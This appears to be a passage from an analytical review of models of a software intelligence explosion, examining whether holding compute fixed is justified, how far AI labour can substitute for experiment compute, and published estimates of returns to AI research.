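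Chan and colleagues also concentrate on software because AI already does much of the work involved. They cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, but that the share of research and development work done with only high-level supervision was just 1% as late as March 2026. The best systems can now complete research tasks that take an expert hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. They still have gaps; GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can complete. Even so, Chan and colleagues expect that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it has clear measures of success and automating it would give a company a large advantage over its competitors.

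All this supports the claim that compute would respond slowly to progress in AI. But compute is already growing because of orders that companies have placed, and it would keep growing during an explosion even if the explosion had no effect on it. The speed argument therefore justifies choosing a path for compute in advance, but it doesn't justify assuming that the path is flat.

The argument is also circular as it stands. Modellers hold compute fixed because they expect an explosion to be quick, then use the fixed-compute model to find out whether it would be quick. They can avoid this by estimating how much compute would have grown by the end of the period the model predicts, and checking whether that growth is small enough to justify holding compute fixed.

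Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The newest estimate, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, is somewhat lower, at 2.6-fold in a year, or a doubling roughly every nine months. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown at about the same pace since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

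The table applies both rates to the previous section's forecasts and to the worked example with r = 1.2, in which efficiency becomes infinite after 9.1 years. The last column shows how much compute growth speeds up research at any given level of software, for λ = 0.6 and the slower rate.

| Forecast | Length | Compute growth at 2.6-fold a year | Compute growth if it doubles every seven months | Faster research |
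|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden's shorter period | 4 months | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Davidson and Houlden's longer period | 1 year | 2.6-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up | 17 months | 3.9-fold | 5.4-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Worked example, r = 1.2 | 9.1 years | 6,000-fold | 50,000-fold | 180-fold |

Over four months, fixed compute is a reasonable approximation. Over nine years it is absurd. To see how much the result changes, let compute grow at a constant rate c. The solution of the equation in the background section then becomes

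A^(β−λ) = 1 + (β−λ) g₀ (e^(λct) − 1)/(λc),

where the fraction at the end has replaced t. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year, c is ln 2.6, or 0.96. Everything else in the example stays the same, and efficiency now becomes infinite after 3.2 years instead of 9.1.

The 17-month calculation changes too. Its λ of 1.40 makes progress unusually sensitive to the number of chips, so if compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the tenfold speed-up arrives after eight or nine months.

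The largest change is in the r = 0.8 case, where progress slows down in the closed model. With growing compute, efficiency rises about 118,000-fold over five years instead of 55-fold, and the growth rate triples instead of falling. This acceleration is not self-sustaining, since the growth rate levels off at four times that of compute and would fall if compute stopped growing. But an outside observer would still see AI progress speed up for years.

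A closed model therefore passes the test only if it predicts a fast explosion. If it predicts a slow one, or none, the modeller has to run it again with compute growing. Extending the current compute trend may be adequate for a year or two, but not for nine years, because whether anybody would pay for 6,000 times as much compute depends on the economy.

Another weakness of the speed argument is that money and existing chips can move much faster than factories can be built. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the output in their economic loop can be the revenue of a single AI company instead of GDP. The company buys more chips as its revenue grows, and this loop is already running. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI finds that the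 size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A company can also move chips from one use to another faster than factories could increase the supply. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Defenders of the speed argument can reply that such shifts have a limit. Once a company uses all its chips for research, it has no more to reassign, and it can outbid its rivals only for the chips that exist. The growth of the world's stock still limits developers as a group. But a single company's research compute may change severalfold over a year or two, and a model of one leading developer should allow for that.

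### Whether the result is a lower bound

A laboratory that sells access to its AI can use the revenue to buy chips for more research. If such sales can only help research, then progress that accelerates without them must accelerate at least as much when they are included. A model that leaves out the economy would then be a safe starting point, because any error from the omission would be an underestimate of the acceleration. Davidson and Houlden had this in mind when they called fixed compute a conservative assumption.

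Cunningham and colleagues' model shows why the reasoning works for helpful loops. Progress in their full model sustains its own acceleration if the following sum is greater than 1:

- the strength of the software loop;
- the strength of the loop in which better AI raises output, and output pays for training compute and data;
- the strength of the loop in which output pays for the compute that research itself uses.

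If better AI raises output and more compute helps research, none of these terms is negative. A software loop with a strength of 1.1 therefore stays above the threshold whatever the other two loops add, while one with a strength of 0.8 needs another 0.2 from them to reach it. The same holds for larger networks of loops that reinforce one another, because adding a helpful link cannot weaken the network.

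Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that AI progress accelerates after full automation if AI improves only AI software, 75% if it also improves chip technology, and 90% if AI and robots also build the chips.

The argument fails for constraints, because including a missing constraint reduces a term already in the sum, whereas including a missing loop adds to the sum. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 if research needs only AI labour. If computing time for experiments matters as much as labour, so that α is 0.5, r falls to 0.6. Both figures describe the same closed laboratory, and the lower one comes from the more complete description. Research tasks that only people can do would have a similar effect.

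Data is another example, and here the laboratory's isolation is itself the problem. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate their own attempts and check them, and research on AI itself may work similarly. In biology, feedback from the real world is slower and costs more. A laboratory with no customers and no contact with other sciences might become very good at optimising its own algorithms but learn little else.

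A real developer could fare worse than one with a fixed stock of chips. It pays for electricity and rents many of its chips, so a sharp rise in prices could leave it with less compute than it started with. As its AI becomes more useful, customers may also offer more for computing time, which gives the developer a reason to take chips away from research. The laboratory behind closed doors has no customers, so it doesn't face this choice.

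Existing estimates of r may be too high for a laboratory with fixed compute. Chan and colleagues warn that these estimates come from years in which compute was growing rapidly, and that some of the progress attributed to software may have depended on that growth. If so, the model leaves out compute growth but still includes some of its effect on software through the value of r.

Forethought acknowledges that its percentages assume no human bottlenecks, such as regulation or conflict, and that the overall likelihood of acceleration is lower. Such bottlenecks already exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But cancelling a data centre only slows the growth of compute, which a closed model already sets to zero. Cancellations therefore weaken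 Forethought's 90% estimate but not its 50% estimate for software alone. Only constraints on the chips a laboratory already has and the work it already does could weaken that lower bound.

Even when no such constraint exists, a lower bound only lets a modeller argue from acceleration in the closed model to acceleration in the world. A slowdown in the closed model does not imply a slowdown in the world, as the example with r = 0.8 showed.

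### Whether software feedback is enough by itself

Another defence is that a closed model can be useful even if it doesn't resemble the world. Physicists study falling objects in a vacuum to separate gravity from air resistance, and a closed model can separate software feedback from everything else in the same way. The model is meant to test whether this feedback alone would be enough to accelerate progress. Compute is held fixed to isolate that feedback, so the assumption should not be judged as a forecast.

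The definition of a software intelligence explosion already leaves the economy out, because it holds human staff and compute fixed. Chan and colleagues estimate the returns to labour alone because they want to know what a software loop could do with roughly constant compute. They say that r would be higher if they counted increases in every input.

The question matters for policy even though nobody will run the experiment. If software feedback is sufficient, cutting off the supply of new chips would not stop an explosion once it had begun. Forethought adds that the answer affects who would be in control. An explosion in software alone would favour whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, who would probably be in the United States and might be a single company. If progress also depended on better chips, the firms that make them in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands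 would have some influence over it. If it depended on building many more factories, countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would be more likely to play a large part.

But sufficiency is a weaker claim than a forecast, and papers in this field often move from one to the other. Davidson and Houlden's use of the word "conservative" is a small sign of this, because fixing compute is conservative only in a prediction about a world where compute grows. Their results also read like predictions, since they give the probability of a certain number of years of progress within a certain number of months. Davidson and Houlden even express the distance to the limits of software in years, by comparing it with recent progress, half of which came from growing compute.

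Forethought does the same in the paper on the three loops. It defines a software intelligence explosion as one that software improvements alone are sufficient to produce, and gives that a probability of about 50%. It then describes three scenarios for what will happen, which it finds fairly plausible. In the gradual one, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates only once AI and robots are building chips. In the bumpy one, software improves rapidly by a factor of about 1,000, then stalls until hardware catches up. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, which shortens the delays in making chips. Predicting any of these scenarios from the 50% estimate requires further assumptions about regulation, investment and how quickly industry can expand, which the estimate does not include.

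In Tadepalli's model, 49% of random draws end in an explosion, a figure that is easy to misread in a similar way. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, and Tadepalli states that it cannot show when a shortage of compute for either would prevent an explosion. His abstract nevertheless describes an explosion as "plausible but uncertain based on historical trends in AI progress," which is a judgement about the world. He is more careful about the 49% figure. The paper's main result, as he presents it, is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

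In the remaining 51% of draws, software feedback alone is not enough, but real progress could still speed up if compute kept growing.

Chan and colleagues separate the two claims more. They attach conditions to the tenfold speed-up where they report it, and they discuss the evidence on compute, data and hard-to-automate tasks separately before concluding that automated research "might soon trigger" an explosion. They base that conclusion on their reading of all this evidence, only part of which comes from the equation.

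A forecast can still use a sufficiency result, but it also needs at least a projected path for compute and a probability that nothing the model omits will prevent the predicted outcome.

### The price of extra parameters

The last argument is that every addition to a model brings in quantities that somebody has to measure, and a badly measured quantity can do more harm than an omission. Cunningham and colleagues count five new elasticities when they add the economy to their model.

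| Response of | To a 1% increase in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output | AI capabilities | Little direct evidence. In a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years |
| AI capabilities | Training compute | Fairly good. The relationship has kept a similar slope across a very wide range of compute |
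| AI capabilities | Data | Almost none. Even companies' spending on data is mostly unknown |
| Algorithmic progress | Compute for experiments | One attempt to estimate how far labour can replace it, with inconclusive results |
| Algorithmic progress | Compute for running AI researchers | No public data on how much companies spend on it |

The true number is arguably nine, because Cunningham and colleagues set another four elasticities to 1 without measuring them. They assume that investment in each of four inputs (data and the three uses of compute) rises in proportion to output.

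A forecaster who guessed all nine would get a wide range of answers, mostly because of the guesses. Smaller models are also easier to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes this case against the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 parameters. METR's model has eight and is meant to be easier to understand and more robust. If compute growth and algorithmic progress continue at current rates, its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032.

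But METR's model takes the growth of compute as an outside input instead of holding compute fixed. This adds very little complexity and avoids the largest error in the nine-year example. The growth rate of compute is also one of the better-measured quantities in this field. Recent estimates for the world's stock lie between 2.6-fold and 3.3-fold a year, whereas Davidson and Houlden's range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Keeping the number of parameters small is a good reason not to model the whole economy, but a poor reason to assume that compute will stop growing.

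Leaving the economic loop out of a model is equivalent to assuming that better AI has no effect on output. This sets the first elasticity in the table to zero, with no uncertainty. Whether zero is close enough depends on how far the software loop is from the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By their figures, each extra point would have to raise research effort by 15% for software feedback alone to sustain an acceleration. They estimate that each point has recently raised it by about 9%, so the software loop has roughly 0.6 of the required strength. The economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4 to sustain an acceleration.

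Training compute has a strong effect on the index, with an elasticity of about 6.5 in the paper's units. Dividing 0.4 by 6.5 gives about 0.06. So if each extra point on the index led to 6% more output, and output paid for proportionally more training compute, the combined loops would reach the threshold, even before counting extra compute for research. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, output would have to grow a little under threefold.

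If output means GDP, no such increase has occurred, and the economic loop is too weak to matter for now. If it means an AI company's budget, such an increase is ordinary, since these companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year. Better models are only one cause of that growth, and a threefold budget buys less than three times the compute if chip prices rise. Investors also finance much of the spending based on their expectations, which can rise or fall faster than revenue.

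## Can software keep improving when compute is fixed?

An AI company that raises more money spends much of it on computing time, and most of its research computing goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the other 90% for training that did not directly shape a released model. A closed laboratory has only the chips it already owns. If AI labour cannot make up for the experiments that more chips would have allowed, the software loop may stall however many AI researchers the laboratory can copy.

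Experiments matter because nobody can reliably work out on paper which changes to an AI system will improve it. To test an idea for filtering training data, for example, a researcher trains one model with the filter and another without it, then compares the two. Better researchers may choose more promising ideas and write the code sooner, but they still have to wait for chips to run the experiments. Tom Davidson sets out the sceptics' argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Automated researchers would at some point have made their experiments use as little compute as possible. Each further gain would then take more experiments than the last, because the easiest discoveries are made first, and progress on fixed compute would slow.

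### How far labour can replace experiments

Economists usually describe such a trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let L be AI labour and E the compute available for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. Together they yield a research effort of

R = [s E^ρ + (1−s) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

The share s measures how much experiments contribute at the start, when 1% more experiment compute raises R by s%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. Research effort then takes the place of the workforce in Jones's equation:

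dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

With E fixed at 1, a 1% rise in L raises R by m%, where

m = (1−s) L^ρ / [s + (1−s) L^ρ]

is labour's current share of research effort. Labour grows in step with A, so a 1% rise in A changes the growth rate of A by (λm − β)%. Progress accelerates when this is positive, which means when rm is greater than 1. The need for experiments reduces the strength of the loop from r to rm, and σ determines what happens to m as AI labour accumulates.

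If σ = 1, the production function becomes R = E^s L^(1−s), and m stays at 1−s. Substituting this into Jones's equation, with E fixed and L proportional to A, gives a rate of progress proportional to A^(1+λ(1−s)−β). The strength of the loop is therefore r(1−s). With s = 0.5, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. An r of 1.2 gives a strength of only 0.6, well below the threshold. Davidson and Houlden assume σ = 1, but their median r of 1.2 already includes this reduction, so halving it would count the reduction twice.

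If σ is above 1, m rises towards 1 as labour accumulates, and the loop's strength rises back towards its full value. With σ = 2, r = 1.2 and s = 0.5, the strength starts at 0.6 and passes 1 once AI labour has grown 25-fold. Progress slows at first, but software keeps improving, so the laboratory eventually reaches that point unless another limit stops it.

If σ is below 1, m falls towards zero. However much labour the laboratory adds, R can never exceed s^(1/ρ), and diminishing returns then lower the growth rate. Progress may still accelerate for a while. With σ = 0.83, r = 3 and s = 0.5, the loop starts at a strength of 1.5 and drops below 1 once labour has grown 32-fold. But in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, labour rises 900-fold on the first day. That alone would cut m from 0.5 to 0.2, so this loop would never accelerate.

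In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the same three cases. They add that for σ below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the stock grows. A constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

The table gives the ceilings on research effort that Davidson calculates for s = 0.5. He equates research effort with the pace of progress. The last column applies the duplication penalty from the equation above, with λ = 0.6.

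| σ | Highest possible research effort | Highest possible pace if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the initial level | 1.5 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times | 16 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 64 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Estimates of σ between labour and capital in the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI used 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval estimated for American manufacturing in 2014. It argued that at this value, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency rose tenfold.

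The size of s is also uncertain. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, s equals the share spent on experiments. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put OpenAI's share in 2024 at 59% to 75%, which gives a loop strength of 0.3 to 0.5 for r = 1.2. AI researchers seem to regard compute as less important than this spending implies. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, they expected a tenfold cut in compute to slow their progress by only 40%. With λ = 0.6, that implies an s of about 0.37 and a loop strength of 0.76. For any of these values of s, a laboratory with r = 1.2 needs σ above 1 or some way around the bottleneck.

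### Evidence from four laboratories

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. Their 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Headcounts come from a commercial database, and compute prices come from rental rates for the chips each company probably used. Wages come from financial statements where these exist and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research work in these years.

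The method relies on relative prices. Let K be a company's research compute, H its staff, w the wage and v the price of a unit of compute. A company that minimises its costs chooses its inputs so that

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/v) + constant.

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade. If σ is above 1, companies should have bought enough extra compute to raise its share of their research budgets. Whitfill and Wu fit this equation while allowing for permanent differences between companies, and find σ = 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 once they allow for errors in the data. At that value of σ, labour and compute would be good substitutes.

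Whitfill and Wu's second version of the model counts experiments instead of compute, because experiments may have to grow with the largest models to be informative about them. It divides research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. In this version σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the data errors included. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

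An invented example shows how the same history can produce both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, a company's staff grows 2.5-fold, and its research compute and the size of its training runs both grow 1,000-fold. Raw compute per researcher has risen 400-fold after a tenfold fall in price, so σ is log 400 / log 10, or 2.6. The result changes if we count frontier-size experiments instead of raw compute. Each experiment now takes 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to a researcher. The company still runs the same number of experiments with 2.5 times as many researchers, so experiments per researcher have fallen 2.5-fold, and σ is log 2.5 / log 100, or 0.2.

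The table gives Whitfill and Wu's main results and several of their checks. The standard errors in brackets allow for errors in the data.

| Sample or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
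| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

Changing the price calculation lowers the left-hand estimate from far above 1 to slightly below it, and below 1 fixed compute eventually stops the acceleration. The evidence for easy substitution is therefore less robust than the main estimate suggests. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this is true only of the right-hand column.

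The right-hand column has a different weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues for the same company and year, in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs. If the true ratio were different but constant, the result would not change, because a constant factor drops out of the logarithms, but a change in the ratio over time would matter. A constant ratio also implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so experiments per researcher can vary only with headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their estimate badly wrong.

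They do not choose between the two versions. The version that counts compute has better data, but adding the size of frontier models to the equation changed σ, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

### Ways around the bottleneck

The second version matters only if researchers need experiments close to the frontier in size. Davidson thinks they may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if researchers can learn from experiments a thousandth of the frontier's size, they can run 1,000 times as many. But this is a one-off gain that doesn't change σ or the condition for an explosion. To keep the loop going, AI systems would have to get steadily better at extrapolating.

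Henry Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch AI, treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a central question in the debate. Some evidently do not, since *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that several of the most valuable past advances did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse.

Davidson also points out that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is evidence against a σ near zero, because in that case having fewer experiments should have slowed progress no matter how many researchers joined the field. The evidence is weaker if the leading companies, which do much of the relevant work, increased their own experiment budgets as fast as their training runs.

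Another reply is that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. Eth and Davidson made this point in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, noting that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If doubling A halves the compute that each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Experiments and AI labour then both grow in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs doubles R whatever the value of σ, even when labour and experiments are perfect complements, so the loop regains its full strength of r.

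This reply weakens the sceptics' argument more than the appeal to small experiments does, because it denies that the essential input is fixed. It requires the compute needed per experiment to fall about as fast as the compute needed per unit of AI labour. If the efficiency of experiments rises only as A^k, with k below 1, and σ is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually limits progress and the strength of the loop is kr. For r = 1.2, k must be greater than 0.83 to keep kr above 1. The reply also doesn't help if researchers need near-frontier experiments and the laboratory uses its better algorithms to train more capable models, because each such experiment then takes as much compute as before. The laboratory could avoid this for a time by holding the capability of its largest models constant and using the gains to run experiments with less compute and to run more copies.

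If experiments needed less compute, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would also change, because the effective price of compute would have fallen faster than rental rates. In the invented example, a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers σ from 2.6 to 1.8.

Some research needs few compute-heavy experiments. Davidson's examples are better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks) and AI systems that generate useful training data. He thinks the production function wrongly treats research as limited by its weakest link, because a laboratory needs only one route to work and will pick the one that relies least on compute. But such routes may offer only limited gains. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level code that carries out a model's calculations runs at 50% efficiency today, it can improve only twofold. Ord also expects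 quick improvements that leave the model itself unchanged to run out.

Davidson's remaining objections concern the use of σ itself. Most estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around whatever has become abundant, and fast-thinking AI systems might do that in days or weeks. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

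These are good reasons to distrust a σ of 0.7 estimated from manufacturing, but they don't show that the true value is higher. Davidson and Houlden's assumption that σ = 1 is just as far from the data. Compute per researcher did change enormously in Whitfill and Wu's data, but the estimate of σ still depends on how one defines an experiment.

Davidson settles on a σ between 0.83 and 1, mainly because he finds the lower ceilings in the table implausible. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers would surely speed up software progress more than tenfold, by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every part of the process. This is a judgement about the outcome that σ is used to predict, so it isn't independent evidence for σ.

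Davidson concludes that compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. By his formula, though, the effect would be noticeable fairly early, since a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort 32-fold if σ is 1 but only tenfold if σ is 0.83. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite these bottlenecks. Whitfill and Cunningham are similarly undecided in a note for METR (2026). They list experiments among several possible bottlenecks and say the evidence is not overwhelming for any of them.

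### Varying the inputs on purpose

More data on a handful of companies is unlikely to settle the question, because wages, chip prices, model sizes and research methods all changed together. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. A laboratory could randomly assign compute budgets to its researchers and record how much each discovers. It could also test systematically how well improvements from small training runs carry over to large ones, although a test at the frontier takes as much compute as training a frontier model, which few organisations have.

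In 2025 Whitfill and Wu announced plans for randomised trials, but no laboratory appears to have published one since. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the data they would like to see. It would give each team random amounts of both labour and experiment compute. Because this would be expensive, they suggest replacing the human teams with AI agents.

Parts of that cheaper version now exist. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which an AI research agent uses a single budget to generate data, train models and evaluate them. An experimenter can change only the budget to see how the agent's results respond to resources. Estimating σ would also require varying the amount of agent labour separately.

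*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that when the same coding agent worked on the same model, runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. But the agents chose how much to use, so the correlation may arise because they continued runs that were already going well. Among runs that used more than three quarters of the budget, the correlation was only 0.12 and compatible with zero.

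METR (2026) measured what research labour achieves per dollar, using a public contest in which entrants try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human work. In preliminary runs, AI agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. These results compare human and AI labour but don't show how well either can replace compute.

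Of the methods Cunningham and colleagues suggest, the easiest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. The three answers show whether a manager believes σ is above or below 1. Suppose doubling the researchers would raise progress by 30% and doubling the compute would raise it by 20%. If σ is 1, the two factors multiply, so doubling both raises progress by 56%. A larger answer means σ is below 1, since each input is worth more when the other is plentiful, and a smaller answer means σ is above 1.

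## Measuring the software loop with data from a growing industry

Knowing σ would tell us how much the need for experiments weakens the software loop, but the loop's strength before that weakening depends on r, the returns to research effort. Estimates of r for AI come from years when the leading companies multiplied their staff, spending and chips, whereas the closed models that use these estimates hold staff and chips fixed.

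### A ratio of two growth rates

The standard estimator follows from Jones's equation in a few lines. With R for research effort, software efficiency grows at the rate

g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β).

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives the change in that growth rate:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A,

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, as on a balanced growth path, g_A does not change and the left-hand side vanishes. That leaves

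r = λ/β = g_A / g_R.

Jones used this relationship to predict the growth of ideas from the growth in the number of researchers. Here both growth rates come from data and are used to estimate r. If software efficiency has doubled twice for each doubling of research effort, r is 2.

The arithmetic is easiest in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Tripling every year is 1.10 log points. According to figures that Tadepalli combines, headcount at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 0.86 log points. If software efficiency triples each year and research effort means headcount, r is 1.10/0.86, or 1.28. If effort is instead half people and half compute, and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, or 1.19 log points, then effort grows by 1.03 log points a year and r falls to 1.07.

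Cunningham and colleagues derive such weights from spending. A company that minimises its costs divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research. If an input takes half the budget, 1% more of it then raises research effort by 0.5%. Research effort therefore grows at the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. Outsiders have only rough estimates of these shares, and no data on what companies spend on running AI researchers.

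The table shows r for several published growth rates of software efficiency and several definitions of research effort.

| Growth in software efficiency | Research and engineering staff across the sector (1.23-fold a year) | Headcount at leading companies (2.4-fold) | Half headcount, half compute (2.8-fold) | One third headcount, two thirds compute (3.0-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
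| 3-fold a year | 5.3 | 1.28 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| 10-fold a year | 11 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The top row uses a rate for small training runs. The middle row uses an estimate for pretraining, the main stage of training, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The bottom row uses a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of development.

Choosing a column means deciding whose research counts. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, point out that OpenAI's work often draws on academic research, which a count of OpenAI's own inputs leaves out. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies' own, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. But methods from outside the leading companies may be less useful, because nobody knows whether they work at the scale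 of the largest models.

Both 1.28 and 1.07 are too high for a laboratory with fixed compute. The headcount version gives 1.28 because it counts progress that extra chips helped to produce as the work of people alone. If σ is 1 and compute contributes half of research effort, holding compute fixed halves the loop's strength from 1.07 to 0.53, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. The same data can therefore put the loop above or below the threshold.

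The estimator also assumes that software has progressed at a steady rate. If progress has been speeding up, the ratio understates r. With β = 0.5 and headcount as the measure of effort, the estimate would be too low by about 0.23 if the growth rate of software rose by 10% a year. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for steady progress weak, and suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, may have sped it up. The two growth rates should also cover the same years, but often they don't. Tadepalli acknowledges dividing efficiency growth from one period by headcount growth from another.

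Even perfect data from a steady period would reveal only r, the ratio of λ to β. The speed of an acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so a good estimate of r could show whether progress accelerates but not how fast.

### The published estimates

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, gives the oldest estimate in the table below, which comes from computer chess. Chess programs have Elo ratings, so researchers can track research output over time. For most of AI, they have only one average growth rate for a whole period.

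Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a simpler method in their 2025 paper for Forethought. They compared how quickly efficiency doubled in particular fields of software with how quickly research inputs grew there, and got a range of 1 to 4. The median of 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden used in their simulation is based mainly on computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill used two measures of research effort. The first is the number of papers published in a field, taken from the OpenAlex catalogue. For language models, they counted papers on natural language processing and deep learning. They then estimated λ and β with Bayesian statistics, starting from priors under which growth is typically exponential. Paper counts miss ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which pass a layer's input directly to a later layer, and this idea owes much to computer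 vision research.

The second measure combines staff and compute at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, with a weight of about two thirds on compute. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1 log points a year, staff by 0.85 and spending on compute by 1.3, which gives an r of about 0.95. This is probably still too high, because the formula uses the quantity of compute rather than spending, and a dollar bought more compute each year. If compute per dollar grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, a rate that Tadepalli cites, r would be about 0.83.

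| Source | Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | Not comparable with the rows below | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | Growth of research inputs | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | Growth of research inputs | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
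| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Papers | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | About 0.95 | None given |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | Headcount at leading companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

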